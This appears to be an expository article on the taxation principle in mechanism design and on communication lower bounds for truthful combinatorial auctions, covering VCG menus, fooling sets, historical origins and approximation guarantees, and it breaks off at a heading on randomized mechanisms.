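# The Taxation Principle and the Communication Complexity of Truthful Mechanisms

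## Auctions, truthful bidding and the cost of communication

The taxation principle is a result in mechanism design, the part of economics that studies rules for people who hold private information and act in their own interests. It says that if honesty is each participant's best policy under a set of rules, those rules amount to showing each participant a price list that depends only on what the others report. The idea grew out of the economics of taxation in the 1970s and early 1980s. *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (Dobzinski 2018, first released in 2016) applied it to communication, showing that in rich enough settings the number of different price lists that might come up largely determines how many bits the participants have to exchange.

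Most of this theory concerns combinatorial auctions, because bidders in them know far more than they can practically tell the auctioneer and may also lie about it. Each problem has good solutions on its own, but Qiu (2026) notes in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* that researchers still know surprisingly little about the two together.

### Selling many items at once

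A combinatorial auction sells m different items to n bidders at the same time and lets the bidders express values for combinations of items. Governments sell radio spectrum licences this way, and airports can do the same with take-off and landing slots. Combinations matter because an item's value to a bidder can depend on which other items the bidder gets. Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2002), in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, give an example of complements, in which a diner would pay $40 for a steak together with a good bottle of wine but only $10 for either alone. In their example of substitutes, a shopper would pay $10 for a blue shirt or a red one, and still only $10 for both.

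A bidder's valuation v assigns a number v(S) to every set of items S, called a bundle. The field assumes that the empty bundle has value 0 and that adding items to a bundle never lowers its value. Each bidder cares only about the items it receives. An allocation gives disjoint bundles S₁, …, Sₙ to the bidders, and its welfare is the sum of their values, v₁(S₁) + … + vₙ(Sₙ). If bidder i pays pᵢ, its utility is vᵢ(Sᵢ) − pᵢ. Welfare excludes payments because they only move money from the bidders to the seller.

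Many auctions guarantee only a fraction of the greatest possible welfare. A guarantee of 1/2 means that the auction always achieves at least half of the optimum. When the guarantee gets worse as m grows, "within a factor r" means at least 1/r of the optimum.

The main obstacle is the size of a valuation. With m items there are 2^m − 1 non-empty bundles, and in general a full report needs a separate number for each, because their values can vary independently. For example, let each non-empty bundle S have the value |S| + ε(S), where |S| is the number of items in S and 0 ≤ ε(S) < 1. Adding an item raises |S| by 1, which outweighs any change in ε(S), so every choice of the ε(S) gives a legitimate valuation. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, point out that 30 items already require more than a billion numbers.

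### Classes of valuations

Restrictions on how items interact can make the problem easier. Each of the standard classes in the table contains the ones above it.

| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | A bundle is worth the sum of its items | Two items worth 3 and 5, together 8 |
| Gross substitutes | Raising the prices of some items never reduces demand for an item whose own price stays the same | Blue shirt 10, red shirt 10, both 10 |
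| Submodular | An item adds no more to a large bundle than to a smaller bundle inside it | Three items worth 2, 2 and 4; any two, or all three, worth 4 |
| XOS | The valuation is the maximum of several additive functions | Any one or two of three items worth 2, all three worth 3 |
| Subadditive | Two bundles together are worth no more than the sum of their separate values | Any one of three items worth 2, any two worth 3, all three worth 5 |
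| General | A larger bundle is worth no less | Steak 10, wine 10, both 40 |

Lehmann and colleagues proved that each of these classes is strictly larger than the one before, and the three-item examples in the table are theirs. In the submodular example, the bidder's value for a set of items is the sum of the item values, capped at 4. At prices 0, 1 and 2, the bidder's best purchase is the first two items, for a profit of 4 − 1 = 3. If the price of the first item rises to 2, the best purchase becomes the third item alone, for a profit of 2. This violates the gross substitutes condition, because the bidder drops the second item even though its price did not change.

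The XOS example fails to be submodular because a second item adds nothing to the first, while a third item then adds 1. It is nevertheless a maximum of additive functions. Three of them credit a single item with 2 and the others with nothing, and a fourth credits every item with 1. In symbols, an XOS valuation has the form

v(S) = max { a₁(S), …, aₜ(S) },

where each aᵣ is additive; Dobzinski calls the aᵣ the clauses of v. Every submodular valuation can take this form. For each order in which a bidder might collect the items, write down the additive function that credits each item with what it adds on arrival. An order that begins with the items of S gives S its exact value, and decreasing returns ensure that no other order gives it more.

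In the subadditive example, suppose some additive clause gave the three items their full value of 5. The two items with the highest values in that clause would together be worth at least 10/3, but any pair is worth only 3. So no set of additive clauses can represent this valuation. The example also contains a hidden complementarity, since a bidder that already owns one item gains 1 from one more item but 3 from two more. Lehmann and colleagues show that submodular valuations are exactly the ones with no such complementarity, whatever the bidder already owns.

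Gross substitutes valuations are special because the exact optimum can be found with polynomial communication, meaning a number of bits bounded by a fixed power of m (and of the number of bidders, when that varies). Under this condition there are always item prices at which every bidder can get a favourite bundle without any two needing the same item, and Nisan and Segal showed how to find such prices with polynomial communication. They also proved that exact optimisation for submodular valuations takes exponential communication. With three or more items, however, a gross substitutes valuation must satisfy an exact equality between certain marginal values, so an arbitrarily small random change to the numbers will almost always destroy the property. Submodular valuations, by contrast, fill a region of positive volume in the space of all valuations.

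Another common type is the single-minded bidder, who wants one particular bundle and assigns the same positive value to every bundle that contains it and 0 to the rest. If that bundle has two or more items, the valuation is not even subadditive.

### When honesty is the best policy

A mechanism consists of a procedure that ends with an allocation and a payment for each bidder, and a prescribed strategy that specifies how a bidder with valuation v should act at every step. In the simplest case, the strategy is "report v". In an auction with several rounds, it might be "answer each question according to v".

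Let v₋ᵢ be the valuations of everyone except bidder i. The mechanism is truthful if, for every bidder i, every vᵢ and every v₋ᵢ, bidder i cannot raise its utility by departing from its prescribed strategy while the others follow theirs. Game theorists call this an ex-post Nash equilibrium, "ex post" because bidder i would have no regrets even after learning the others' valuations. A dominant strategy must meet a stronger requirement. It must be best for bidder i whatever the others do, even if their behaviour is not consistent with any valuation.

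Dobzinski illustrates the difference with a second-price auction for one item, in which the higher of two bidders wins and pays the other's bid. If both submit sealed bids at the same time, bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy, because a bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay. Now suppose the first bidder bids openly, and the second has decided to answer a bid of 1 with 0.99 and any other bid with 1. A first bidder who values the item at 5 and bids 5 wins at a price of 1, for a utility of 4. If they bid 1 instead, they win at 0.99, for a utility of 4.01. Any first bidder who values the item at more than 1 gains in the same way, so truthful bidding is no longer a dominant strategy.

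The sequential auction is still truthful in the ex-post sense. A second bidder who follows the prescribed strategy bids its own value regardless of what it has heard, so it would never bid 0.99 after one first bid and 1 after another. Truthful bidding can fail to be the first bidder's best choice only if the second bidder behaves in a way that fits no valuation.

Dobzinski adopts the ex-post definition of truthfulness because it suits auctions with several rounds. Every dominant-strategy mechanism also satisfies this definition, so a communication lower bound for truthful mechanisms applies to dominant-strategy ones too. A lower bound for dominant-strategy mechanisms may not apply to all truthful ones, however. Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2020) proved in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* that requiring dominant strategies can increase communication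 exponentially.

### The VCG rule

One general recipe makes honesty optimal in any auction that maximises welfare. It carries the names of the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. The VCG mechanism picks an allocation (S₁, …, Sₙ) with the highest total reported value and charges bidder i the loss that its presence causes the others:

pᵢ = W₋ᵢ − (sum of vⱼ(Sⱼ) over all j other than i),

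where W₋ᵢ is the best total the others could have reached if bidder i had stayed away. Substituting this payment into bidder i's utility gives

vᵢ(Sᵢ) − pᵢ = [ vᵢ(Sᵢ) + sum of vⱼ(Sⱼ) over all j other than i ] − W₋ᵢ.

Bidder i cannot influence W₋ᵢ. The expression in brackets is the total welfare, computed from bidder i's true value and the others' reports. When bidder i reports honestly, the mechanism picks the allocation that maximizes this total, so a lie can only leave it the same or make it smaller.

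Suppose the diner, who values the steak at 10, the wine at 10 and both together at 40, bids against a rival with additive values of 15 for the steak and 12 for the wine. Giving both to the diner yields a total value of 40, and no other allocation yields more than 27. The diner wins both and pays 27, the value the rival would have received if the diner had not bid. With one item for sale, the rule reduces to the second-price auction.

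With two bidders, a bidder who wins bundle S pays v(M) − v(M∖S), where v is the rival's valuation, M is the set of all items, and M∖S is the set of items left after removing S. So the diner would have paid 27 − 12 = 15 for the steak alone. These prices form a list that depends only on the rival, and by the taxation principle, every truthful mechanism follows this pattern.

The argument for honesty holds whatever the others report, so truthful bidding is a dominant strategy when reports are sealed. When the bidders instead find the optimum through a conversation in several rounds, truthfulness is generally only an ex-post equilibrium, as in the sequential second-price auction. The argument also requires the allocation to be exactly optimal. If an auction only approximates the optimum, a bidder may be able to raise the bracketed expression by lying, and then the same payment formula no longer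 guarantees truthfulness. Exact optimisation takes exponential communication for submodular and more general valuations, so VCG solves the incentive problem but is impractical for large auctions.

### Mechanisms that toss coins

Unlike a deterministic mechanism, one that uses randomness can be truthful in a stronger or a weaker sense. A universally truthful mechanism chooses at random among deterministic truthful mechanisms, so honesty is best even for a bidder who knows the result of that choice. In a mechanism that is truthful in expectation, honesty is guaranteed only to maximise the bidder's expected utility, averaged over the mechanism's random choices.

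Two mechanisms for selling one item to a single bidder with a value v between 0 and 1 show the difference between universal truthfulness and truthfulness in expectation. In the first, the seller draws a price r uniformly between 0 and 1 and sells at that price if the bid b is at least r. Bidding v is optimal for every r, so this mechanism is universally truthful. In the second, the seller allocates the item in the same way but charges b²/2 whether or not the bidder wins. The expected utility is vb − b²/2, which is largest at b = v, so this mechanism is truthful in expectation. But a bidder with value 0.6 who knew that r was 0.8 would not bid honestly. An honest bid would lose and the bidder would still pay 0.18, while a bid of 0.8 would win the item for 0.32, for a utility of 0.28. For any given bid, the chance of winning and the average payment are the same in both mechanisms, but only the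 first remains truthful if the bidder learns r before bidding.

The distinction matters for impossibility results. If no deterministic truthful mechanism that uses few bits performs well on some random mixture of auctions, then no lottery over such mechanisms does either, so the bound also applies to universally truthful mechanisms. This argument does not cover mechanisms that are truthful only in expectation.

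### Protocols and transcripts

Communication complexity, which Andrew Yao founded in 1979, counts the bits that people must exchange to compute something that depends on all their private inputs. In the basic model, Alice holds an input x, Bob holds an input y, and they want to compute a known function f(x, y). They agree in advance on a protocol, in which the bits sent so far determine who speaks next, when to stop and what the answer is. Each speaker sends one bit, which depends only on the earlier bits and their own input.

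The transcript is the complete sequence of bits sent. A protocol's worst case is the length of its longest transcript, and the communication complexity of f is the smallest worst case among protocols that are correct on every input. In an auction, the inputs are the bidders' valuations, every bidder hears every bit, and the output consists of the allocation and the payments. The communication complexity of a mechanism A is written cc(A).

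Two players can often need far fewer bits when both may speak than when only one may, and any proof of a lower bound must account for this. Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, gives an example in which both players know a network of N points. Alice holds a set of points that are all linked to one another, and Bob holds a set with no links inside it. The two sets can share at most one point, and the players want to know whether they do. If only Alice may speak, she needs a number of bits proportional to N.

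In conversation, Alice names a point in her set with fewer than N/2 links, if she has one. If Bob does not hold that point, both players discard every point not linked to it, because the rest of Alice's set must be among its neighbours. If Alice has no such point, Bob names one of his with at least N/2 links, and unless Alice holds it, they discard all its neighbours. If neither can name a point, the sets have no point in common. Each round takes about log N bits and removes about half the network, so on the order of (log N)² bits are enough.

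### The exchange property and fooling sets

Most of the lower bounds in this field depend on a simple fact about transcripts that limits what any communication protocol can achieve.

The **exchange property** is that if the inputs (x, y) and (x′, y′) produce the same transcript, then (x, y′) and (x′, y) produce it as well.

To prove it, let z be the common transcript of (x, y) and (x′, y′), and run the protocol on (x, y′). Suppose the bits sent so far match the beginning of z, as they do before anyone has spoken. The history determines who speaks next. If it is Alice, her bit depends only on x and the history, which are the same as in the run on (x, y), so she sends the next bit of z. If it is Bob, his bit depends only on y′ and the history, which are the same as in the run on (x′, y′), so he also sends the next bit of z. By induction, the transcript is z. The argument for (x′, y) is the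 same with the roles reversed.

The inputs that lead to any one transcript therefore form a "rectangle", which consists of every pairing of an input from some set of Alice's possible inputs with an input from some set of Bob's. The protocol gives the same answer for every pair in the rectangle. In an auction with many bidders, one bidder can play Alice's role and all the others together can play Bob's.

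This property lets us prove lower bounds by counting. A fooling set for f is a collection of input pairs on which f has the same answer, chosen so that for any two pairs (x, y) and (x′, y′) in it, at least one of the crossed pairs (x, y′) and (x′, y) has a different answer. Two members of a fooling set cannot share a transcript. If they did, the crossed pairs would share it too, and the protocol would give the wrong answer on at least one of them. A protocol that exchanges at most c bits has at most 2^c transcripts, so if f has a fooling set with K members, c must be at least log₂ K.

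Set disjointness is the standard example. Alice holds a set S and Bob a set T, both drawn from t known elements, and they want to know whether the sets have no element in common. The fooling set pairs every S with its complement, the set of elements that S lacks, which gives 2^t disjoint pairs. If two sets S and S′ differ, one of them, say S, contains an element that the other lacks. That element belongs both to S and to the complement of S′, so this crossed pair intersects. The 2^t pairs therefore need 2^t different transcripts, and the answer "not disjoint" needs at least one more. Distinguishing at least 2^t + 1 transcripts takes at least t + 1 bits. Alice can achieve this by sending her whole set as t bits and letting Bob reply with the one-bit answer, so disjointness takes exactly t + 1 bits, as Leach (2026) sets out in *Infinite Communication Complexity and KW Games*.

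Disjointness still requires communication proportional to t when the players may toss coins and err a third of the time. Deciding whether two t-bit strings are equal also requires t + 1 bits without randomness, by almost the same fooling set, but Roughgarden notes that if the players share random bits, a constant number of bits of communication is enough, however long the strings.

Finding the best allocation in an auction can require solving a very large disjointness problem. Let m, the number of items, be even, and let each bidder have value 0 for any bundle with fewer than m/2 items and 1 for any bundle with more. For bundles of exactly m/2 items, Alice has value 1 for S if S is on her private list and 0 otherwise, while Bob has value 1 for the complement of S if S is on his list and 0 otherwise. Welfare can be 2 only if each bidder gets exactly half the items and some S is on both lists.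 Once the bidders have found the best allocation, they therefore need at most two more bits, to report whether each has value 1, to determine whether their lists overlap. With 30 items there are 155,117,520 bundles of half the items, and the bidders must exchange at least about that many bits.

### Limited precision and unlimited computing power

Counting bits makes sense only if each value can be written in a limited number of them. A single value with infinitely many digits could require an infinitely long message, and every auction would then look impossible for a reason unrelated to bundles. Values are therefore usually restricted to integers, or multiples of some small unit, whose length in bits is polynomial in m. Qiu allows 2^poly(m) different values, which can include numbers on a doubly exponential scale that are still short to write down.

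Dobzinski fixes a precision of k bits and also requires a protocol built for higher precision to give the same allocation and prices whenever the input fits into fewer bits. This requirement helps in proofs that test a mechanism on artificial valuations somewhat larger than any price it charges. The extra bits raise the communication by at most a factor polynomial in m.

Economists have traditionally measured communication by counting real numbers instead of bits. This creates the opposite problem, because a sender can encode many numbers in one by interleaving their digits. Nisan and Segal, who study both measures, rule this out by requiring that a small error in a message cause only a small error in its meaning.

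In this model, each bit can be any function of the speaker's input and the history, however hard to compute. The lower bounds therefore hold without any conjecture such as P ≠ NP, and they hold even for bidders who cooperate in good faith. An auction that needs few bits of communication can still require hard computation. Additive bidders with a spending cap, like the one in the submodular example, can describe their valuations completely with m + 1 numbers each, but Lehmann and colleagues proved that finding the best allocation among them is NP-hard.

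## 1970s to 1980s: Every truthful mechanism amounts to a price list for each bidder

Economists arrived at the taxation principle while asking how far a government can redistribute income when it cannot observe what people are able to earn. In a model that William Vickrey sketched in 1945 and James Mirrlees developed in 1971, workers differ in skill, and only they know how skilled they are. If the government also knew, and if people want more leisure as they get richer, its best plan would be to give everyone the same consumption and ask the more skilled to work more. But a skilled worker could then consume just as much and work less by claiming to be unskilled, so the plan fails when the government has to rely on what people tell it.

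### From tax schedules to menus

The economist Peter Hammond came to this problem while teaching public economics at the University of Essex in the 1970s. Under the standard theorems of welfare economics, a competitive market can reach almost any efficient outcome after suitable lump-sum transfers, but a government would need private information to choose those transfers. According to Mongin's *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (2019), Hammond presented an early answer at a Stanford workshop in 1977. He published it in 1979 as *Straightforward Individual Incentive Compatibility in Large Economies*.

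That paper deals with an economy so large that no single person affects the overall distribution of tastes and skills. A mechanism asks people to report their private characteristics and assigns each of them a trade, meaning the goods they receive and the goods or labour they give up. Honesty is optimal for everyone exactly when each person gets their favourite trade from a budget set that does not depend on their own report. Hammond (2004) restates this result in *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures* and proves it in a few lines. A person's budget set contains every trade they could obtain by changing their report. If honesty is optimal, nothing in the set is better than the trade that an honest report brings. Conversely, if people always get a favourite trade from a set that their report cannot change, a lie can only bring them another trade from the same set, which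 is no better.

The budget set may still depend on anything the government can observe. Pension systems, for example, offer different terms to people with different dates of birth.

To see the connection with taxes, suppose a government wants its less skilled workers to earn 20,000 and consume 24,000, and its more skilled workers to earn 60,000 and consume 45,000. If neither group prefers the other's position, the government can achieve this without asking anyone about their skill. It can announce that people who earn 20,000 receive 4,000, people who earn 60,000 pay 15,000, and any other income is taxed at a prohibitive rate. Each group then chooses the income intended for it. The government also cannot let two people with the same earnings consume different amounts based on what they say about themselves, because the one who consumes less would say whatever the other said.

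Roger Guesnerie reached a very similar result in work begun in 1981, and Hammond credits him with the name "taxation principle". In Guesnerie's version, a redistributive mechanism gives no reason to lie if and only if people whom the government cannot tell apart all face the same, generally nonlinear, budget constraint after taxes and subsidies. His book *A Contribution to the Pure Theory of Taxation* (1995) develops the theory and treats tax systems as "information extracting devices". Jean-Charles Rochet used the name in the title of *The taxation principle and multi-time Hamilton-Jacobi equations* (1985). It is less clear who used it first. Renes and Zoutman's *When a Price is Enough* (2014) traces it to Rochet's paper and Guesnerie's book, both of which applied Hammond's result to taxation. Hammond's recollection also points to Guesnerie's 1981 work.

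A budget set built this way can look quite unlike a market. In Hammond's example, scholars care mostly about books and prodigals mostly about showy consumption. The government offers one bundle heavy in books and another heavy in luxuries. Each group prefers its own bundle, so nobody lies, even though the luxury bundle is worth more at market prices and the scheme therefore moves wealth from scholars to prodigals. This redistribution depends on the gap between the two types. When types vary smoothly, Hammond showed that an honest and efficient mechanism cannot base lump-sum transfers on private characteristics. Under similar conditions, public goods have to be financed by a poll tax, the same charge for everyone, which Hammond noted could be difficult to collect.

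Renes and Zoutman object that the tax system in Hammond's proof has limited appeal for governments, because it prohibits every combination of choices that the planner did not assign to somebody. People in a market economy can usually combine work, saving and consumption as they like, and a tax that looks right for each choice separately may fail when they combine choices. The objection is much weaker for auctions because, as Renes and Zoutman point out, an auctioneer can decide what to sell and how to bundle it.

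### The fair play principle

Researchers in Moscow developed a similar idea for planning inside organisations. V. N. Burkov of the Institute of Control Sciences founded the theory of active systems in 1969. In its basic model, a central body assigns plans to subordinates who know more than it does about their own capabilities. Burkov's "fair play principle" was to give each subordinate the plan that would suit them best if their report were true, so they have no reason to misreport.

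Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, matches this work with its Western counterpart. The closest match to the taxation principle is a theorem that Burkov and Enaleev published in 1985. Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for every subordinate if and only if each subordinate has a set of plans that depends only on the others' messages, and the centre always picks the plan in that set that is best according to the subordinate's report. The Moscow school proves that such a set must exist by taking all the plans that a subordinate could reach by changing their own message, as Hammond does with trades. But the number of participants here is finite, so one person's message can affect what the others are offered. This makes the theorem closer than Hammond's to the form that auctions need.

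Novikov treats the two lines as parallel discoveries, since neither cited the other. The fair play idea was in print by 1970, nine years before Hammond's paper, but the two-way theorem appeared six years after Hammond's paper. Novikov leads the school that grew out of Burkov's, and the survey is partly an argument for that school's place in the history. But the mathematical correspondence does not depend on Novikov's authority, because the two theorems have the same form and nearly the same proof.

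Without payments, a menu is a set of options. Suppose three people must agree on a number between 0 and 100. Each has an ideal number and likes others less the further they are from it, and the rule picks the median of the three reports. If two of them report 30 and 60, the third can bring about any number from 30 to 60 but no others. If the third person reports honestly, an ideal of 45 leads to 45, and an ideal of 80 leads to 60, the closest available number. Honesty is optimal because the rule always picks the third person's favourite from a range that the other two determine.

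Menus can also differ greatly in size from one person to another. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if there are at least three possible outcomes and people may rank them in any strict order, the only strategy-proof rules that can produce every outcome are dictatorships. The dictator's menu contains every outcome, while everyone else's contains only the dictator's choice.

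### The principle for auctions and its proof

In an auction, each option is a bundle and a payment. Since all bidders value money the same way, the set of options reduces to a price list.

Fix a bidder i and the valuations v₋ᵢ of all the others. A menu π gives every bundle S a price π(S), which may be infinite if the bundle is not for sale. The **taxation principle** is that a mechanism is truthful if and only if, for every i and every v₋ᵢ, there is a menu π, independent of vᵢ, such that bidder i always receives a bundle S that maximises

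vᵢ(S) − π(S)

and pays π(S).

Suppose first that the mechanism is truthful. With v₋ᵢ fixed, suppose also that bidder i would win the same bundle S with either of two valuations, vᵢ and vᵢ′, but would pay 7 with vᵢ and 5 with vᵢ′. A bidder whose true valuation is vᵢ could then behave as if it were vᵢ′, win the same bundle and save 2. This contradicts truthfulness, so bidder i must pay the same amount for S with every valuation that leads to winning it. Let π(S) be that payment, or infinity if bidder i cannot win S with any valuation.

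It remains to check that bidder i always gets a favourite from this menu. Suppose that honest behaviour brings bundle S, but some other bundle T would be better:

vᵢ(T) − π(T) > vᵢ(S) − π(S).

Then π(T) is finite, so some valuation vᵢ′ would let bidder i win T and pay π(T). The bidder would gain by reporting vᵢ′, which again contradicts truthfulness.

Conversely, suppose a mechanism always gives each bidder i a favourite from a menu that depends only on v₋ᵢ. If bidder i reports a false valuation, the menu stays the same, and the bidder receives some bundle from it at the listed price. This cannot be better for the bidder than the favourite, so the mechanism is truthful.

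The argument holds for any truthful mechanism, regardless of how it works internally or how good its allocations are. It covers an auction that maximises welfare, one that ignores most of the bids, and one that always gives everything to the same bidder for free.

### Monotone menus

The menu in the proof can contain many infinite prices, but we can tidy it up without changing what anyone receives. A menu is monotone if a larger bundle never costs less than a smaller bundle it contains.

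Among bundles that bidder i can actually win, this is automatic. If T is part of S and S were cheaper, the bidder would always prefer S, because it is worth at least as much as T. The bidder would then never take T. For a bundle that no valuation wins, replace the infinite price with the lowest price of any bundle that contains it:

π′(T) = min { π(S) : S contains T }.

A bidder who bought T at this new price could have bought the larger bundle for the same price, so the new offer is never better than the existing one. For example, if an auction sells items a and b only as a pair for 3, its menu can also list a alone for 3 and b alone for 3. A bidder who wants only a may be indifferent between a and the pair, but the mechanism can still allocate the pair.

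The price of the empty bundle can be set to 0 in a similar way. If a mechanism charges bidder i an entry fee or pays the bidder for turning up, the amount depends only on the others' valuations. Subtracting it from every price changes the payments but not the differences between prices, so the bidder's favourite bundles, the allocation and its welfare stay the same. In most auctions the price of the empty bundle is already 0, since a bidder who wins nothing pays nothing.

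With these conventions, no price is negative, and an honest bidder never ends up with negative utility, because taking nothing for 0 is always an option. The conventions also solve a problem in auctions with several rounds, where a bidder could give answers that fit no valuation, such as a lower value for a pair of items than for one of them. The auctioneer can then give that bidder nothing and charge nothing, which is never better for the bidder than honesty.

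### The menus behind the VCG mechanism

The VCG payment rule leads directly to a menu for any number of bidders. Write W(T) for the greatest total value that the bidders other than i could get by dividing the items in T among themselves. They would get W(M) from the full set of items M if bidder i stayed away, and they get W(M∖S) if bidder i takes S, so the price of S is

π(S) = W(M) − W(M∖S).

This price depends only on the other bidders. It is 0 for the empty bundle and never falls as S grows, so it needs no adjustment. With a single rival, W is the rival's valuation v, and the formula reduces to the two-bidder price v(M) − v(M∖S). Because VCG ties each bidder's utility to total welfare, a bidder who picks their favourite bundle from this menu also maximizes total welfare.

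Suppose Alice values item a at 3, item b at 2 and both at 4, while Bob values them at 4, 2 and 5. Alice's valuation determines Bob's menu:

| Bundle | Bob's price | Bob's value | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 4 − 2 = 2 | 4 | 2 |
| b | 4 − 3 = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 4 − 0 = 4 | 5 | 1 |

Bob takes a and pays 2. Alice's menu, computed from Bob's valuation, offers a for 3, b for 1 and both for 5. Her best choice is b, for a utility of 1, so she and Bob choose different items. Welfare is 4 + 2 = 6, the highest of any allocation. Giving Alice a and Bob b would yield 5, as would giving Bob both items, and giving Alice both would yield 4.

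Bob could work out Alice's entire valuation from his menu. The price of 4 for both items is her value for both, and subtracting the price of a from it gives her value for b, which is 2. Different valuations for Alice therefore always produce different menus, which matters when the number of menus is used to bound communication.

### What a menu leaves open

The prices on these menus differ from shop prices. They are personal, since item a costs Alice 3 and Bob 2. Each bundle has its own price, and Bob pays more for the pair than for its items separately. Each bidder's prices also depend on the other bidders' valuations. If Alice valued both items together at 4.5 instead of 4, Bob would face a price 0.5 higher for every bundle except the empty one.

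Ordinary price tags are a special case of the principle. Suppose a seller asks 2 for a and 1.5 for b and serves Alice first. She buys a, for a utility of 1, and Bob then buys b, for a utility of 0.5. Both do best by choosing honestly. Bob's menu lists only b, for 1.5. Although the price tags are fixed, his menu depends on Alice's valuation because her choice determines what is left. Welfare is only 5, because the seller set the prices without knowing that Bob had more use for a.

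The bundles that bidders choose must also be disjoint. If Alice and Bob could both choose from the seller's full list at once, they would both want a. A designer therefore cannot write each bidder's menu without regard to the other bidders. This problem does not arise with only one buyer, and economists who study that case often design the menu directly. For instance, Yang and Dworczak (2026), in *Searchable Menus*, ask which menus a person can search by moving from one option to a better neighbouring one without getting stuck. They treat an income tax as a menu of earnings and consumption, as in the original theory, and find that when people's preferences vary widely enough, the tax schedules with this property are exactly the progressive ones.

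In an auction, even a compatible set of menus may not determine who gets what. If Bob valued b at 3 instead of 2, he and Alice would each be indifferent between a and b at their own prices. They could not both have the same item, so the mechanism would need a further rule to break the tie.

The principle also guarantees that a menu exists but, as Dobzinski stresses, gives no guidance on how to find one. With two bidders this is no great obstacle, because each knows everything that determines the other's menu, but with three, that information may be split between the other two. Suppose Carol joins the auction, values b at 3 and has no use for a. Alice and Carol could together get 6 from both items, and 3 from b alone, so the VCG price of a for Bob rises from 2 to 3. Carol does not want a, but she raises its price because Alice can no longer fall back on b if Bob takes a. Neither Alice nor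 Carol could work out Bob's new price without hearing from the other.

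## 2002 to 2015: Truthful auctions fall far behind ordinary protocols

The VCG mechanism rewards honesty only if the bidders can find the best allocation. In *The Communication Complexity of Efficient Allocation Problems* (2002), the computer scientist Noam Nisan and the economist Ilya Segal asked how much bidders would have to communicate to find it, even if nobody wanted to lie. They proved the exponential lower bounds mentioned earlier for submodular and general valuations. Their 2006 version explains these bounds by showing that any protocol that finds the best allocation also reveals prices for all the bundles, and that at these prices each bidder prefers the bundle they receive.

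### Why exact optimisation is so expensive

Two bidders are enough for the argument. Whatever Alice's valuation v is, let Bob have the "dual" valuation

ṽ(S) = v(M) − v(M∖S).

This is the VCG menu that Alice's valuation creates for Bob, so Bob values every bundle at exactly its VCG price. If Alice gets T and Bob gets the rest, their total welfare is v(T) + (v(M) − v(T)) = v(M), so every way of dividing up all the items is equally good.

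Now take another valuation w with its dual w̃, and suppose that the pairs (v, ṽ) and (w, w̃) lead to the same transcript, which gives S to Alice and the other items to Bob. By the exchange property, the crossed pairs (v, w̃) and (w, ṽ) lead to this allocation too, so it must also be optimal for them. For (v, w̃), giving T to Alice yields v(T) + w(M) − w(T). Since no T does better than S,

v(S) − w(S) ≥ v(T) − w(T) for every T.

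The other crossed pair gives the same inequality with v and w swapped, so v(T) − w(T) is the same for every T. Both valuations are 0 on the empty bundle, so this difference is 0 and v = w. Different valuations for Alice therefore need different transcripts, so the bidders must exchange at least as many bits as Alice would need to describe her whole valuation.

As in the disjointness example, the bound is exponential even if every bundle is worth either 0 or 1. In that case a protocol that misses the optimum loses at least half of it, so the same bound applies to any protocol that guarantees more than half the optimum with two bidders. For 40 items, Nisan and Segal put the minimum communication at about 16 gigabytes, or 164 years of continuous typing. Guaranteeing half is easy, because the auctioneer can sell all the items as one bundle to whoever values it most.

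With n bidders and m items, selling all the items as one bundle guarantees 1/n of the optimum, and doing better takes exponential communication as long as n is well below √m. When there are more bidders, a simple greedy protocol guarantees 1/√m. At each stage, every bidder who has not yet won anything names the bundle S of remaining items with the highest ratio of value to √|S|. The bidder with the highest ratio gets that bundle and leaves. The best possible guarantee for general valuations without exponential communication is therefore about 1/√m.

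Submodular valuations need a different construction, because the dual of a submodular valuation is itself submodular only if both are additive. Nisan and Segal used valuations for which every optimal allocation splits the items evenly, and let the values of the half-sized bundles vary between 1 − 1/m and 1. There are still exponentially many values to communicate, but choosing the wrong allocation loses very little welfare. The bound therefore rules out only near-perfect approximations, those with guarantees above 1 − 1/(2m).

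For gross substitutes valuations, the dual argument again works only for additive valuations and gives a bound of just m numbers. The polynomial protocol for this class searches for suitable item prices. The auctioneer proposes a price for each item and a target utility for each bidder, and any bidder who could beat their target at those prices names a bundle that does so. The ellipsoid method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, uses these answers to choose the next proposal and needs only polynomially many rounds. Repeating the process without each bidder in turn gives the VCG payments, and the total communication is at most n + 1 times the original. Gross substitutes bidders can therefore have an exactly optimal, ex-post truthful auction.

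### Guarantees with and without incentives

For richer classes of valuations, the practical question is how good an approximation bidders can reach with polynomial communication. The table compares the best guarantees for bidders who follow instructions with those of the best deterministic truthful mechanisms found so far. The figures come from *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (Ron, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) and from Qiu.

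| Valuations | Best fraction when incentives are ignored | Best known deterministic truthful guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| General | Order 1/√m | Within a factor of order m/log m |
| Subadditive | 1/2 | Within a factor of order √(m/log m) |
| XOS | 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632 | Within a factor of order √(m/log m) |
| Submodular | Between 1 − 1/e + 1/100,000 and 1 − 1/(2e) ≈ 0.816 | Within a factor of order √(m/log m) |
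| Gross substitutes | Exact optimum | Exact optimum |

The figure for submodular valuations is a range because the exact value is still unknown. Researchers have a protocol that achieves the lower end and have proved that no polynomial protocol can beat the upper end.

With 65,536 items, and ignoring the constants that these orders of magnitude hide, ordinary protocols guarantee 1/256 of the optimum for general valuations, while truthful mechanisms guarantee 1/4,096. For subadditive valuations, ordinary protocols guarantee 1/2 and truthful mechanisms 1/64. In 2015 the truthful approximation factors were slightly worse, at m/√(log m) for general valuations and √m for the three classes below them.

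Most of the non-truthful guarantees have matching impossibility results, but the truthful ones do not. Truthful mechanisms may be inherently worse, or nobody may have found the best ones yet. According to Dobzinski, no impossibility result known in 2016 was specific to truthful mechanisms with unrestricted communication, although some were known for those limited to querying the values of particular bundles. Researchers have since proved a few for unrestricted communication. *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025) describes them as rare and limited to restricted settings.

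### Much better guarantees with randomness

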